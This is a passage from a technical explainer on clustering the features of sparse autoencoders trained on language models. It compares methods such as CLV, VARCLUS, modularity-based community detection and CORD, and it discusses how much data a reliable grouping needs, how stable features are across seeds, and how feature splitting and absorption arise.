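A single standardised feature has an eigenvalue of 1, so the example starts with $T=4$. A pair with correlation $r$ has eigenvalues $1+|r|$ and $1-|r|$. Merging A and B therefore lowers $T$ by $1+1-1.8=0.2$, and merging C and D lowers it by $1+1-1.6=0.4$. The matrix for all four features has eigenvalues of 1.92, 1.48, 0.40 and 0.20, so the last merge lowers $T$ by $1.8+1.6-1.92\approx1.48$. Vigneau, Qannari and colleagues (2006), in *Classification de variables autour de composantes latentes*, suggest using a large jump in the size of this decrease to guide where to cut the tree. Here the jump from 0.4 to 1.48 suggests two groups.

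| Method | A with B | C with D | The two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single, complete or average linkage on $1-r$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| CLV, directional groups | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.48 |
| CLV, local groups | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.93 |

Average linkage and directional CLV find the same pairs, but CLV has a larger jump at the last merge. This is because the loss from a CLV merge grows with the size of the groups, while the average dissimilarity between unrelated groups is 1 however many features they contain. Merging two unrelated groups of ten near-copies each would give a CLV loss of almost 10, because one component can't represent both groups.

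### Reassigning features

A hierarchical method never undoes a merge, even one that can later turn out to be poor, so CLV uses the tree only as a starting point. After cutting the tree into $K$ groups, it alternates between recomputing each group's component and moving every feature to the group whose component has the highest squared covariance with it, or the highest plain covariance for local groups. It stops when no feature moves. This procedure is much like k-means, the standard method for clustering rows. Vigneau and Chen (2016), in *Dimensionality reduction by clustering of variables while setting aside atypical variables*, say that two or three rounds are usually enough on real data.

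Suppose the starting groups are {A, B, C} and {D}. C has a squared covariance of 0.05 with its own group's component and 0.36 with D. The algorithm therefore moves C to D's group, which raises $T$ from 2.82 to 3.40, the best possible value for two groups.

Now suppose the starting groups are {A, C} and {B, D}. A has a squared covariance of 0.55 with its own group's component and 0.37 with the other's, so it stays in its group, as do the other three features. The algorithm stops at once with $T=2.2$, even though A and B are the most similar pair in the table. The features stay in the wrong groups because each one makes up half of its own group's component.

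*Properties and extensions of the clustering of variables around latent components* shows that CLV's hierarchical algorithm finds the correct groups under weak conditions, while the result of reassignment depends on where it starts. Vigneau and Chen recommend starting reassignment from the hierarchical result for up to a few hundred variables. With more variables, an analyst can run reassignment from perhaps 100 random starts and keep the result with the highest total.

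### Features that move in opposite directions

Replacing B with B′ = −B shows how each method treats negative correlations. B′ has a correlation of −0.8 with A and −0.1 with C and D.

Directional CLV gives the same groups and losses as before, because squaring removes the sign. Linkage on $1-|r|$ also gives the same results as before, while linkage on $1-r$ puts A and B′ at a distance of 1.8 and doesn't join them until the final merge.

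Local CLV also separates A and B′. Its component is the average of the group's columns, rescaled to variance 1, and A and B′ nearly cancel when averaged, so merging them would lower the clustering criterion by 1.37. The algorithm instead merges C and D first (a loss of 0.21), then adds A (0.64) and finally B′ (1.25). With two groups, A is grouped with C and D, although its correlation with each is only 0.1, and B′ is alone.

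Analysts of preference data want to keep negatively correlated variables apart, because these variables represent consumers with opposite tastes. Vigneau, Qannari and colleagues grouped 233 French, German and Polish consumers by how they rated eight coffees, using a variant of the local method that also took account of the coffees' sensory profiles. One group of 82 liked intense, bitter coffees with a thick texture, and the other group of 151 preferred sweet and chocolatey ones. The two groups' components describe opposite directions of taste, so a method that ignored the sign of the correlations could have put these consumers together.

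The 2006 paper also has a slightly different criterion for local groups. It measures how much variance is lost when the average of a group replaces each of its columns, and the cost of merging $G$ and $H$ is

$$\frac{|G||H|}{|G|+|H|}\,\mathrm{var}(\bar x_G-\bar x_H),$$

where $\bar x_G$ is the average column in $G$. This is Ward's criterion, familiar from the clustering of rows. In the original example, the costs are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.5, almost the same as for directional groups.

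### ClustOfVar and binary records

ClustOfVar, the R package by Chavent and colleagues, uses the directional criterion on standardised columns and merges clusters by the same rule as CLV. It also accepts categorical variables, such as the soil on which a wine was grown. For these it replaces the squared correlation with the correlation ratio $\eta^2$, the share of the component's variance that lies between categories.

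A record of whether a feature fired is a variable with two categories. Vigneau and colleagues give a formula that shows what happens to it:

$$\eta^2=\sum_m (1-f_m)\,r_m^2 .$$

Here $f_m$ is the share of inputs in category $m$, and $r_m$ is the correlation between the component and a column that is 1 for that category and 0 otherwise. With two categories, the two correlations differ only in sign and the weights add to 1, so the correlation ratio equals the squared correlation with either column.

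ClustOfVar on firing records is therefore equivalent to directional CLV on zeros and ones, and the loss from merging two features is $1-|\phi|$. This measure has the same limits as phi. For example, the Golden Gate feature never fires without the general bridge feature, but their phi is 0.31, so the loss from merging them is 0.69, compared with 1 for an unrelated pair.

The package ignores the signs of correlations throughout, and its tree doesn't show them. In the decathlon data, Chavent and colleagues point out that long jump and the 400 metres join early because they are negatively correlated. Good athletes jump further and run the 400 metres in less time. Shot put and discus also join early, but they are positively correlated. An analyst has to check the correlations to tell the two cases apart.

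ClustOfVar also has a k-means version, which starts from randomly chosen variables. With six groups on the Loire wines, this version achieved 51% of the possible improvement over a single group using ten random starts, compared with 57% for the hierarchical version.

### VARCLUS splits from the top

VARCLUS, a procedure in the statistical software SAS, aims for the same total as directional CLV but works in the opposite direction. According to SAS's *The VARCLUS Procedure* (2020), it begins with all the variables in one cluster and by default repeats these steps:

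1. Find the cluster with the largest second eigenvalue, the variance captured by its second principal component. If that eigenvalue is not above 1, stop.
2. Rotate the cluster's first two principal components so that each variable depends mainly on one of them. Then split the cluster in two by grouping every variable with whichever rotated component it correlates with more strongly, ignoring the sign.
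3. Reassign variables between clusters to increase the total variance that the cluster components explain.

In the example, the second eigenvalue of the four features is 1.48, so VARCLUS splits them. Rotation gives one component for A and B and another for C and D. The second eigenvalues of the new clusters are 0.2 and 0.4, so the procedure stops. The split raises the variance explained from 48% to 85%.

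The manual's example uses eight body measurements of 305 schoolgirls. With all eight in one cluster, the second eigenvalue is 1.77. VARCLUS splits them into a cluster of length measurements (height, arm span, forearm and lower leg) and a cluster of bulk measurements (weight, hip width, chest girth and chest width), with second eigenvalues of 0.24 and 0.48.

Step 3 has two phases. The faster one works like CLV's reassignment, and it would also get stuck at {A, C} and {B, D}. The slower one moves one variable at a time and recomputes the components to see whether the total goes up. Moving A to the other group gives {C} and {A, B, D} and raises the total from 2.2 to 2.82. Moving D to join C then raises it to 3.4. So the slower phase can escape a poor start, but it takes much longer when there are many variables.

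By default, VARCLUS ignores the signs of correlations. Its centroid option uses unweighted averages as components, as local CLV does, but the fast phase still assigns variables by squared correlation. Vigneau, Qannari and colleagues question this step because a variable could join a cluster whose average it is negatively correlated with.

They also ran CLV and VARCLUS on 24 psychological tests taken by 145 children, asking for three groups. CLV's components explained 47.3% of the variance and VARCLUS's explained 47.1%, but the groups were quite different. One method's groups had 10, 5 and 9 tests, and the other's had 8, 10 and 6. A good score on explained variance therefore doesn't mean the groups are the only reasonable ones.

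### Eigenvalues and redundancy

The eigenvalues of a cluster's correlation matrix add up to the number of features in the cluster, and their sizes show how many separate patterns those features follow. If the first eigenvalue is close to that sum, every feature is nearly a rescaled copy of the first principal component, possibly with its sign reversed. If the second eigenvalue is also large, the features follow at least two patterns, and no single feature can represent the cluster.

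| Cluster | Eigenvalues | Share of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.80, 0.20 | 90% |
| C and D | 1.60, 0.40 | 80% |
| A, B, C and D | 1.92, 1.48, 0.40, 0.20 | 48% |
| Ten features, every correlation 0.95 | 9.55, then nine of 0.05 | 96% |
| Ten features, every correlation 0.3 | 3.70, then nine of 0.70 | 37% |
| One general and four specific features | 2, 1, 1, 1, 0 | 40% |

When CLV merges two groups, its criterion drops by at most the second eigenvalue of the merged group. In the four-feature example, the drop equals that eigenvalue at every merge. A merge that causes a large drop therefore always produces a cluster whose features vary along at least two dimensions.

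A small second eigenvalue is not enough to show redundancy, however. The ten features with correlations of 0.3 have a second eigenvalue of 0.7, so VARCLUS would leave them together by default. Their common factor accounts for only 37% of their variance, and any one of them would be a poor substitute for the others. A pair never meets the default criterion for splitting, because its second eigenvalue is $1-|r|$, which can't exceed 1. In the manual's data on police officers, one cluster contains only the ratings for appearance and physical ability. Its component explains 69% of their variance, but the correlation between them is only 0.38. To find duplicates, an analyst should look at the share of variance the first component explains, or set a much lower threshold for the second eigenvalue.

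The last row of the table shows a kind of redundancy that pairwise comparisons miss. Suppose a general bridge feature fires exactly when one of four specific bridge features does, and the four are rare, equally common and never fire together. The general feature has a phi of about 0.5 with each specific feature, and the specific features have a phi of about 0 with each other, so no two features are duplicates. But the smallest eigenvalue is zero because the general feature's firing record is the sum of the other four. An analyst could delete that record and reconstruct it perfectly from them. The eigenvalues of 1 reflect how the specific features still distinguish which bridge the text is about.

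These eigenvalues measure only redundancy in firing. For A and B, they would be 1.8 and 0.2 whether the two features added parallel or perpendicular vectors.

Eigenvalues can also miss redundancy in direction or effect. The firing records of Zhang and Wang's two determiner features have a correlation of about 0.05, which gives eigenvalues of roughly 1.05 and 0.95. The features are unrelated by this test, although they have similar decoder directions and similar effects when added to the model.

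### Thousands or millions of features

Most of these methods were designed for tens or hundreds of variables. An SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million feature pairs. At four bytes each, their correlations take up roughly half a gigabyte, which an ordinary computer can handle. An SAE with 34 million features has about 580 trillion pairs.

Time is often the tighter limit. *Hierarchical Agglomerative Graph Clustering in Nearly-Linear Time* (2021) gives a running time proportional to $m^3$ for hierarchical clustering of $m$ items in general, and to $m^2$ for single, complete, average and Ward linkage. These times exclude computing the similarities. VARCLUS's default method of forming the initial clusters takes time proportional to $m^3$. Vigneau and colleagues timed the hierarchical methods on 2,000 genes, and their CLV package took 393 seconds while ClustOfVar took 4,942. With 16,384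 features, CLV would take about seven hours if its time grew with the square of the number of variables, and two and a half days if it grew with the cube. The k-means version takes time roughly proportional to the number of variables, but the analyst has to choose the number of groups in advance.

Sparsity greatly reduces the number of pairs an analyst needs to store. Most pairs of rare features never fire together, and their correlation is then so close to zero that leaving it out loses almost nothing. A token on which 300 features fire adds to the counts of only about 45,000 pairs, however large the dictionary is. The analyst can store only the pairs that occur, as a graph with features as nodes and similarities as weighted edges. The 2021 paper's graph-based algorithms take time nearly proportional to the number of edges. However, *It's Hard to HAC with Average Linkage!* (2024) gives theoretical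 evidence that exact average linkage probably has no efficient algorithm, even with many processors working in parallel.

### Community detection

Once the data are in a graph, the usual substitute for hierarchical clustering is *community detection*, which looks for groups of nodes with more weight between them than expected. Let $w_{jk}$ be the weight of the edge between features $j$ and $k$, $s_j$ the sum of the weights at $j$, and $W$ the sum of all the $s_j$. The most common criterion is modularity:

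$$Q=\frac{1}{W}\sum_{j,k}\left(w_{jk}-\gamma\,\frac{s_js_k}{W}\right)[\,j\text{ and }k\text{ in the same group}\,].$$

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The term $s_js_k/W$ is the expected weight if edges were placed at random but each node kept its total edge weight, and $\gamma$ is a resolution setting, normally 1.

With the correlations as weights, A and B each have a total of 1.0, C and D each have 0.8, and $W$ is 3.6. The expected weight between A and B is 0.28, below the actual 0.8, so grouping them raises modularity. The expected weight between A and C is 0.22, above the actual 0.1, so grouping them lowers it. The pairs A, B and C, D give $Q=0.27$, while a single group of four gives 0.

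To find a high value of $Q$, the Louvain algorithm moves nodes between communities as long as that raises modularity, then turns each community into a single node and repeats the process on the smaller graph (*From Leiden to Pleasure Island*, 2025). The moves resemble CLV's reassignment step, and *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) combines Louvain and k-means in one algorithm. *HDLouvain* (2026) reports a running time roughly proportional to the number of edges. Louvain sometimes returns a community whose parts aren't connected to each other within it, which the newer Leiden algorithm fixes. The results can also vary from run to run, so *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025), which groups neurons in language models, keeps the best of 100 runs.

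Community detection largely avoids chaining, because one strong edge between two groups has to outweigh the expected weight between all their members. In the playlist network, Leiden divided the giant component into 65 communities. But maximizing modularity can merge small groups just because the graph is large. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) mentions this *resolution limit* as a drawback of Louvain.

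In the four-feature example, the actual weight between the two pairs is 0.4, the sum of four correlations of 0.1. The expected weight is $2.0\times1.6/3.6=0.89$, so the pairs stay separate. If many other features with no edges to these four are added, raising $W$ to 36, the expected weight falls to 0.09. This is below the actual 0.4, so merging the pairs now raises modularity, even though the correlations among A, B, C and D have not changed. Setting $\gamma$ above 4.5 would separate the pairs again, but the right value depends on the size of the graph. This is a serious problem for anyone looking for small sets of duplicates in a dictionary of thousands of features.

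Correlations are also difficult to use as edge weights because they can be negative and they constrain one another. If A has a correlation of 0.8 with B, and B has one of 0.8 with C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.28, but the formula for expected weight assumes no such constraints. *Configuration model for correlation matrices preserving the node strength* (2018) warns that applying ordinary community detection to correlations gives biased results. *Community detection for correlation matrices* (2013) addresses this problem by replacing the expected weight in modularity with one suited to correlations. According to *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023), when modularity is redefined in this way, the correlations that remain after subtracting the expected ones are positive overall within each community and negative overall between communities.

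The analyst usually drops weak edges before clustering, and the threshold for dropping them affects the result. Neuman, Smiljanić and Rosvall (2025), in *Reliable data clustering with Bayesian community detection*, argue that choosing a threshold before clustering can impose structure where there is none. Their method uses one criterion, the length of the shortest description of the data, to choose both the threshold and the clusters. It returns a single cluster if it finds no real structure.

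### One group for each feature

All the methods so far put each feature in exactly one group. Suppose a fifth feature, E, has a correlation of 0.5 with each of A, B, C and D. E might be a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, with A and B about bridges and C and D about San Francisco. Under average linkage, E is equally close to both pairs. Directional CLV groups it with C and D, because that merge reduces the CLV criterion by only 0.53, compared with 0.59 for merging E with A and B. The difference arises only because C and D are less correlated with each other than A and B are, so their component shifts further towards E when E joins them. The final list of groups would show E as a San Francisco feature, without showing that the two options were nearly tied.

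Features that are uncorrelated with all the others cause a different problem. Suppose F has zero correlation with the original four features, and the analyst asks for two groups. Adding F to either pair lowers CLV's criterion by exactly 1, while merging the pairs lowers it by 1.48, so CLV adds F to one of the pairs arbitrarily. Average linkage puts F at a distance of 1 from everything and the two pairs at 0.9 from each other, so it merges the pairs and leaves F alone. Neither grouping is right, and an SAE can have thousands of features like F.

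Vigneau and Chen tested this with simulated tables of 85 variables, in which 65 formed four real groups and 20 were pure noise. Standard CLV found the four groups but added about five noise variables to each. When they asked for five groups, the extra one consisted of about nine noise variables that had nothing in common.

Their remedy is to add a "noise cluster" for any variable whose correlation with every component is below a threshold $\rho$. At $\rho=0.5$ and with four groups, it collected an average of 19.84 of the 20 noise variables and none of the real ones. The separation was less clear in real data from a survey of older people's health and eating habits, where a threshold of 0.4 put a third of the 48 variables in the noise cluster. With SAE features, the upper bound on phi would put some specific features in the noise cluster only because they are much rarer than the general ones.

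A noise cluster doesn't help with E, which belongs to two groups. For overlapping groups, SAS's *Clustering Variables* recommends factor rotation, which gives each variable a weight on every factor instead of a single label. E could then have a substantial weight on both bridges and San Francisco. The guide suggests running VARCLUS as well and comparing how much variance each method explains. The drawback of overlapping groups is that they have no clear boundaries, so the analyst has to decide how large a weight counts as membership.

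## How much data a reliable grouping needs

The four-feature example treated the correlations as known. In practice, an analyst estimates them from a finite sample of inputs, and a clustering algorithm will return groups even when the differences between correlations are due only to chance. To judge whether the groups are right, the analyst needs a definition of the right groups that doesn't depend on the sample. Bunea, Giraud and Luo (2015) point out in *Minimax Optimal Variable Clustering in G-Models via CORD* that hierarchical clustering and k-means don't provide one.

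### Blocks of features

Their simplest candidate is the *G-latent model*, where G stands for the grouping. Each group $G_k$ has a hidden variable $Z_k$, and every feature $a$ in the group is a noisy copy of it:

$$x_a = Z_k + E_a .$$

The noise terms $E_a$ are independent of each other and of the hidden variables, and have the same variance within a group.

The *G-block model* is broader. It requires only that features in the same group have equal variances and covary in the same way with all the other features. The covariance matrix then has the form

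$$\Sigma = A\,C A^{\top} + \Gamma .$$

The matrix $A$ has a row for each feature and a column for each group, with a 1 where the feature belongs to the group. The matrix $C$ contains one covariance for each pair of groups, and one for pairs of features within each group. $\Gamma$ is diagonal and adds the rest of each feature's variance. In the four-feature example, the groups {A, B} and {C, D} fit this model exactly. The matrix $C$ has 0.8 and 0.6 on its diagonal and 0.1 elsewhere, and $\Gamma$ adds 0.2 for features A and B and 0.4 for features C and D.

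To find the blocks, Bunea and colleagues compare two features by their correlations with every third feature:

$$\mathrm{CORD}(a,b)=\max_{c\neq a,b}\,|r_{ac}-r_{bc}| .$$

CORD is short for "correlation differences". Once the columns have variance 1, CORD is zero exactly when two features share a block. It is 0 for A and B, and it is 0.7 for A and C because B has a correlation of 0.8 with A and 0.1 with C. The smallest CORD between features in different blocks is the *separation*, which measures how easy the blocks are to tell apart.

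The CORD algorithm starts with the pair of features with the lowest value. If that value is above a threshold, one of the two features becomes its own group. Otherwise, the group consists of every feature within the threshold of either member of the pair. The algorithm removes the group and repeats, so the analyst doesn't have to choose the number of groups in advance.

### Sharing a block without firing together

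CORD ignores the correlation between $a$ and $b$, so two features that never fire together can still share a block. The French and German features each fire on 1% of inputs but never on the same input, so their phi is −0.01. A third feature that fires on all the French and German texts and on nothing else would have a phi of 0.70 with each of them. If every other feature also correlates equally with French and German, their CORD is zero and they form a block. A method that groups features by their correlation with each other would treat the two as unrelated.

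Bunea and colleagues give a starker example, with correlations of −0.5 inside each of two blocks and 0 between them. No G-latent model can produce these blocks, because the correlation within a group would have to equal the variance of its hidden variable, and a variance can't be negative.

However, a single third feature can separate a pair. A Paris feature would probably fire more often with the French feature than with the German one, and CORD would detect the difference. Exact blocks are therefore unlikely in a real SAE, although Bunea and colleagues later showed that the method still works when the blocks are slightly inexact.

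Exact duplicates also have a CORD of zero, so a block may consist of duplicates or of mutually exclusive alternatives. The analyst has to check the correlations inside the block to tell which.

### The recovery threshold

When two features are unrelated, their sample correlation typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of independent inputs. With $p$ features there are about $p^2/2$ pairs, and for normally distributed data the largest of these errors is about $2\sqrt{\ln p/n}$. Differences in correlation much smaller than this can't be reliably distinguished from sampling error.

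Bunea and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this limit. If the separation may be as small as about $0.6\sqrt{\log p/n}$, every method gets the groups wrong at least one time in seven on some correlation matrix. The limit has the same order whether the groups are few or many, large or small. They prove that CORD finds the exact groups with high probability when the separation is more than about $25\sqrt{\log p/n}$. In practice they use a threshold of $2\sqrt{\log p/n}$, which is also the default in the R package *cord*.

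For 16,384 features, the values are:

| Independent inputs | $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ | No reliable method below | Usual CORD threshold | Proven sufficient above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.031 | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 0.0031 | 0.0019 | 0.0062 | 0.078 |
| 100 million | 0.00031 | 0.00019 | 0.00062 | 0.0078 |

With 10,000 inputs, the phi of −0.01 between French and German could easily be due to chance. Two unrelated features with the same firing rates would fire together only about once in such a sample, so never seeing them together is weak evidence of a negative correlation. With a million inputs they would fire together about 100 times, and a count of zero would be unlikely to occur by chance even once among 134 million pairs. If each feature fired on 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%, the same certainty would take 100 times as many inputs. The correlation of 0.70 with the general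 language feature is easy to detect in either sample.

### What PECOK adds

Larger groups should be easier to find, since averaging their members cancels some of the noise. CORD's threshold doesn't reflect this because it compares features one pair at a time. Bunea, Giraud and colleagues (2016), in *PECOK*, measure separation in the G-latent model by the average squared difference between two hidden variables, $E[(Z_j-Z_k)^2]$. As a multiple of the noise variance, the smallest difference that any method can reliably detect is of the order of

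$$\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{nm}},\ \frac{\log p}{n}\right),$$

where $m$ is the size of the smallest group.

Ordinary k-means can miss the correct groups even with unlimited data. Noise increases the distances between features in the same group, so if one group is much noisier than the others, k-means may split it and merge two less noisy ones. PECOK first estimates each feature's noise variance and subtracts it from the diagonal of the covariance matrix. It then solves a version of the k-means problem in which a feature's group membership can take intermediate values, which removes the poor local solutions where ordinary k-means can get stuck.

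The benefit for SAEs is less clear. PECOK's guarantee replaces $\log p$ with the number of groups when that is larger. For 16,384 features in groups of 20, there are about 820 groups, while $\log p$ is 9.7. With 10,000 inputs, the guarantee requires a squared difference of about 0.08 times the noise variance, before constants, compared with a theoretical limit of 0.007. PECOK also solves for a full $p \times p$ matrix, and its inventors recommend CORD-type methods when $p$ is large.

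### Why SAE data need more inputs

These results assume that the rows are independent and that the columns are normally distributed, or can be made so by stretching or compressing each one. SAE tables break both assumptions.

Tokens from the same document share a topic, a language and a style, so they are not independent. A standard formula from survey sampling estimates the number of independent inputs by dividing the number of tokens by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is now the number of tokens per document and $\rho$ is the correlation within a document of the quantity being averaged. With a $\rho$ of 0.1, a million tokens from 2,000 documents of 500 tokens each are equivalent to only about 20,000 independent inputs, which raises $\sqrt{\log p/n}$ from 0.003 to 0.022.

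Rare firing makes large chance correlations more common than the normal theory predicts. Suppose all 16,384 features are unrelated and each fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs. About 1% of pairs will fire together on one input, giving a phi of 0.1. About 5,400 pairs will fire together on two, giving a phi of 0.2, and about a dozen will reach 0.3. All of these correlations exceed the usual CORD threshold of 0.062.

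A few very strong firings can have an even larger effect on the Pearson correlation. Suppose two features each fire on 100 of 10,000 inputs and overlap on one, as chance would predict. If both fire with strength 30 on that input and strength 1 on the other 99 inputs where each fires, their phi is 0 but their correlation is 0.90.

Bunea and colleagues usually estimate correlations from Kendall's tau to avoid sensitivity to extreme values. Tau takes inputs two at a time and checks whether both features rank them in the same order. But an SAE feature is zero on most inputs, so most pairs of inputs are tied, and their formula counts ties as zero. Two identical features that fire on 1% of inputs would get a tau of only 0.02, which converts to a correlation of 0.03. For SAE features, an analyst would need a version that corrects for ties, or a different measure.

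### Choosing the number of groups

CORD requires a threshold instead of a number of groups. To set it from the data, Bunea and colleagues split the rows in half and form groups from one half at several thresholds. For each grouping, they replace the correlations within every block by their average and compare the result with the correlations in the other half. They choose the threshold that gives the closest match. The match is worse when groups are too coarse, because the averages combine true correlations that differ, or too fine, because the averages retain noise from the first half.

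They applied this to the daily returns of 91 large American companies over 755 trading days and got 30 groups. One contained only Home Depot and Lowe's, two home improvement chains. K-means, also set to 30 groups, added Starbucks to that group.

In simulations with up to 1,600 variables in ten groups, CORD recovered the exact groups almost every time once the sample was large enough for the theory to apply. K-means and hierarchical clustering almost never did, even when given 1,000 observations and the correct number of groups. However, the comparison favours CORD because the simulated data came from block models.

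For SAE features, both halves should consist of whole documents. If tokens from one document end up in both, the second half is not an independent check.

### Resampling documents

A bootstrap tests whether a grouping depends on the particular inputs in the sample. The analyst draws documents at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original sample, keeps every token in each, and clusters the features again. After perhaps 100 repetitions, the analyst can see which groups recur. The R package documented in Vigneau and Cariou (2022), *Clustering of Variables Around Latent Variables*, bootstraps CLV for each possible number of groups, but it resamples single rows. If each row is a token, this would break up the documents and make the groups look more stable than they are.

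The package reports two measures of agreement between groupings. The Rand index (RI) is the share of feature pairs that both groupings treat alike, either together in both or apart in both. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects it for chance:

$$\mathrm{ARI}=\frac{\mathrm{RI}-E[\mathrm{RI}]}{1-E[\mathrm{RI}]} ,$$

where $E[\mathrm{RI}]$ is the value expected from random groupings with the same group sizes. The correction is essential for SAEs. If 16,384 features are divided at random into groups of four, and then again, the two groupings have a Rand index of 0.9996, because nearly all pairs are apart in both. Their ARI is about 0. In the simulations of Bunea and colleagues, k-means and hierarchical clustering levelled off at an ARI of about 0.8, so they found most of the structure without getting it exactly right.

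### Features that belong nowhere

Some features have no real group, so their placement will change from one resample to the next. Vigneau and Chen's noise cluster gives them a fixed place. Its correlation threshold, $\rho$, defaults to 0.3 in the R package.

That default is too low for small groups. The component of a local group is the average of its features, so each feature contributes to the component it is compared with. Even if the group's $m$ features are unrelated, each has a correlation of $1/\sqrt m$ with the component. This is 0.71 for two features and stays above 0.3 for groups of up to 11. An analyst looking for pairs of duplicates therefore can't rely on the noise cluster to break up accidental pairs, and should also check the correlations between the members.

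CORD produces something similar without an extra setting. Features that are uncorrelated with everything all have zero correlation with other features, so CORD puts them in the same block. In an SAE this block could be very large, since many rare features have only weak correlations. The block should be left out of the ARI, because if two groupings both put the same 10,000 features in a noise cluster, their agreement on those 50 million pairs will outweigh any disagreement about the small groups.

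### Training the SAE again

Resampling the inputs keeps the same features, but retraining the SAE from a different random starting point, or *seed*, can replace many of them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) matched the features of two SAEs one to one to maximize their average cosine similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 for both. Only 42% of features were shared for Pythia-160M (32,768 features per SAE) and 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B (131,000 per SAE). Many of the unshared features still had good explanations.

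In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) used a looser test, counting a feature as reappearing in another SAE if it had a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 with some feature there. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. About 52% of the features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable features fired on fewer tokens (0.18% on average, versus 0.44% for stable ones), so their correlations are also harder to estimate. SAEs trained with a sparsity penalty were more consistent, with 81% of features stable and 0.3% unstable, but they explained less of the variance in the activations (83% versus 89%).

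The number of features allowed to fire at once, $K$, also matters. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M at each of three values of $K$. About 64% of features were stable with $K=64$, 56% with $K=128$ and 3% with $K=256$. Many features never fired with $K=256$, but only about 16% of those that did were stable. With $K=64$ and $K=128$, stable features and their matches had a median firing correlation of 0.90, so their columns in the table are similar too. Features with close neighbours in decoder direction were more likely to be stable than isolated ones, which is encouraging for grouping.

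In all three studies, the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order. Lim and colleagues note that this probably makes the features easier to match.

A group of features can be more reproducible than the individual features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of one SAE lie mostly in the same lower-dimensional part of activation space as those of another. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 20 of 100 true features lay in a single plane. SAEs trained with different seeds found the plane but divided it differently, so the features learned there reappeared in another SAE only about 25% of the time.

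Comparing groups member by member would miss this kind of agreement. If each feature independently had a 42% chance of having a match in the second SAE, only 3% of four-feature groups would have a match for every member. It may be better to run both SAEs on the same inputs and correlate their cluster components, which doesn't require matching features.

Checking whether features agree between seeds can reveal problems that explanation scores don't. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights, most of the features that were stable across seeds disappeared, but automatic explanations of the features could still score well.

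A grouping that survives both resampling and retraining is repeatable for that model and that kind of text, but it may still not correspond to a concept. The question-and-answer layout and the software topic would be grouped together every time, because each new sample and SAE would draw on the same sort of forum threads.

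## How sparse autoencoders split, merge and duplicate concepts

A clustering algorithm can only group the features an SAE provides, and the SAE's training objective doesn't require one feature per concept. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with little total activation or, in a TopK SAE, with only $K$ active features per input. An SAE can often meet this objective better by splitting a concept across several features, learning a feature that doesn't fire on some examples of its concept, or combining two concepts in one feature.

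### Splitting

Feature splitting spreads one concept over several narrower features. In an example from *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a single mathematics feature splits into separate features for algebra, geometry and other branches.

Suppose that every text about algebra or geometry has a mathematics component of strength 3 and a perpendicular component of strength 1 for its own branch. Three possible dictionaries give these results for each text:

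| Features in the dictionary | Features firing | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mathematics, algebra, geometry | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Algebra with mathematics, geometry with mathematics | 1 | 3.16 | 0 |

The last dictionary is split. Each of its features adds one branch to the mathematics component, so the feature's value is $\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\approx3.16$. The split dictionary reconstructs the texts as well as the three-feature dictionary, with a lower penalty and one fewer feature firing. Compared with a single mathematics feature, it removes all the error for an extra penalty of 0.16. An SAE with room for more features can therefore lower its training loss by splitting the ones it has.

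The split algebra and geometry features have a decoder cosine of 0.9, because most of what each one adds is mathematics. But they fire together only on texts that cover both branches. The table of inputs by features no longer has a mathematics column. An analyst could recreate it by adding the algebra and geometry columns, but would see no reason to from their correlation. Something similar happens when an SAE represents a curved concept, such as a date, with many features that each cover a short stretch of the curve.

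### Absorption

In feature absorption, a general feature remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Jin and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that does not activate on "short" and "small", because features for those words carry the first-letter information instead. They cite earlier work that found absorption in hundreds of language-model SAEs.

In the earlier bridge example, 1,000 of 100,000 inputs mention bridges, and 100 of those mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions and each have a strength of 1. If each has its own feature, both features fire on the 100 shared inputs, with a penalty of 2 each time. If the Golden Gate feature instead adds a combined direction for both concepts, the general feature doesn't need to fire on those inputs, and the penalty drops to $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. The total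 penalty across all inputs falls from 1,100 to 1,041, with the same reconstruction. A TopK SAE also benefits, because it can use the freed slot for another feature.

The probability that the general feature fires when the specific one does falls from 1 to 0, and the phi coefficient between their activations falls from 0.31 to −0.003. Their decoder directions, which would otherwise have been perpendicular, now have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

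Comparison with a second SAE might not reveal the hole. If the second SAE has a complete bridge feature, the formulas of Suvorikova and colleagues give it an activation cosine of $\sqrt{0.9}\approx0.95$ with the incomplete one. The two features therefore look like a good match, even though the incomplete one never fires on the Golden Gate Bridge.

Absorption can also be partial. If the general feature fires at half strength on the shared inputs and the specific one makes up the rest, the penalty is $0.5+\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.62$. Jin and colleagues prove that, for the same reconstruction, more absorption always gives a lower sparsity penalty. In a TopK SAE, absorption doesn't reduce the number of active features until the general feature stops firing completely on those inputs.

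Grandien and colleagues call the partial form "soft" absorption. The rank correlation they used to detect it was positive on average in every type of SAE, but each type had a substantial number of groups where it was negative. Soft absorption doesn't show up in firing records, because both features still fire. It does lower the Pearson correlation, but a low value could have other causes.

### Hedging

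Hedging is the reverse of splitting. When a dictionary has too few features to represent two correlated concepts separately, one feature may represent a mixture of both.

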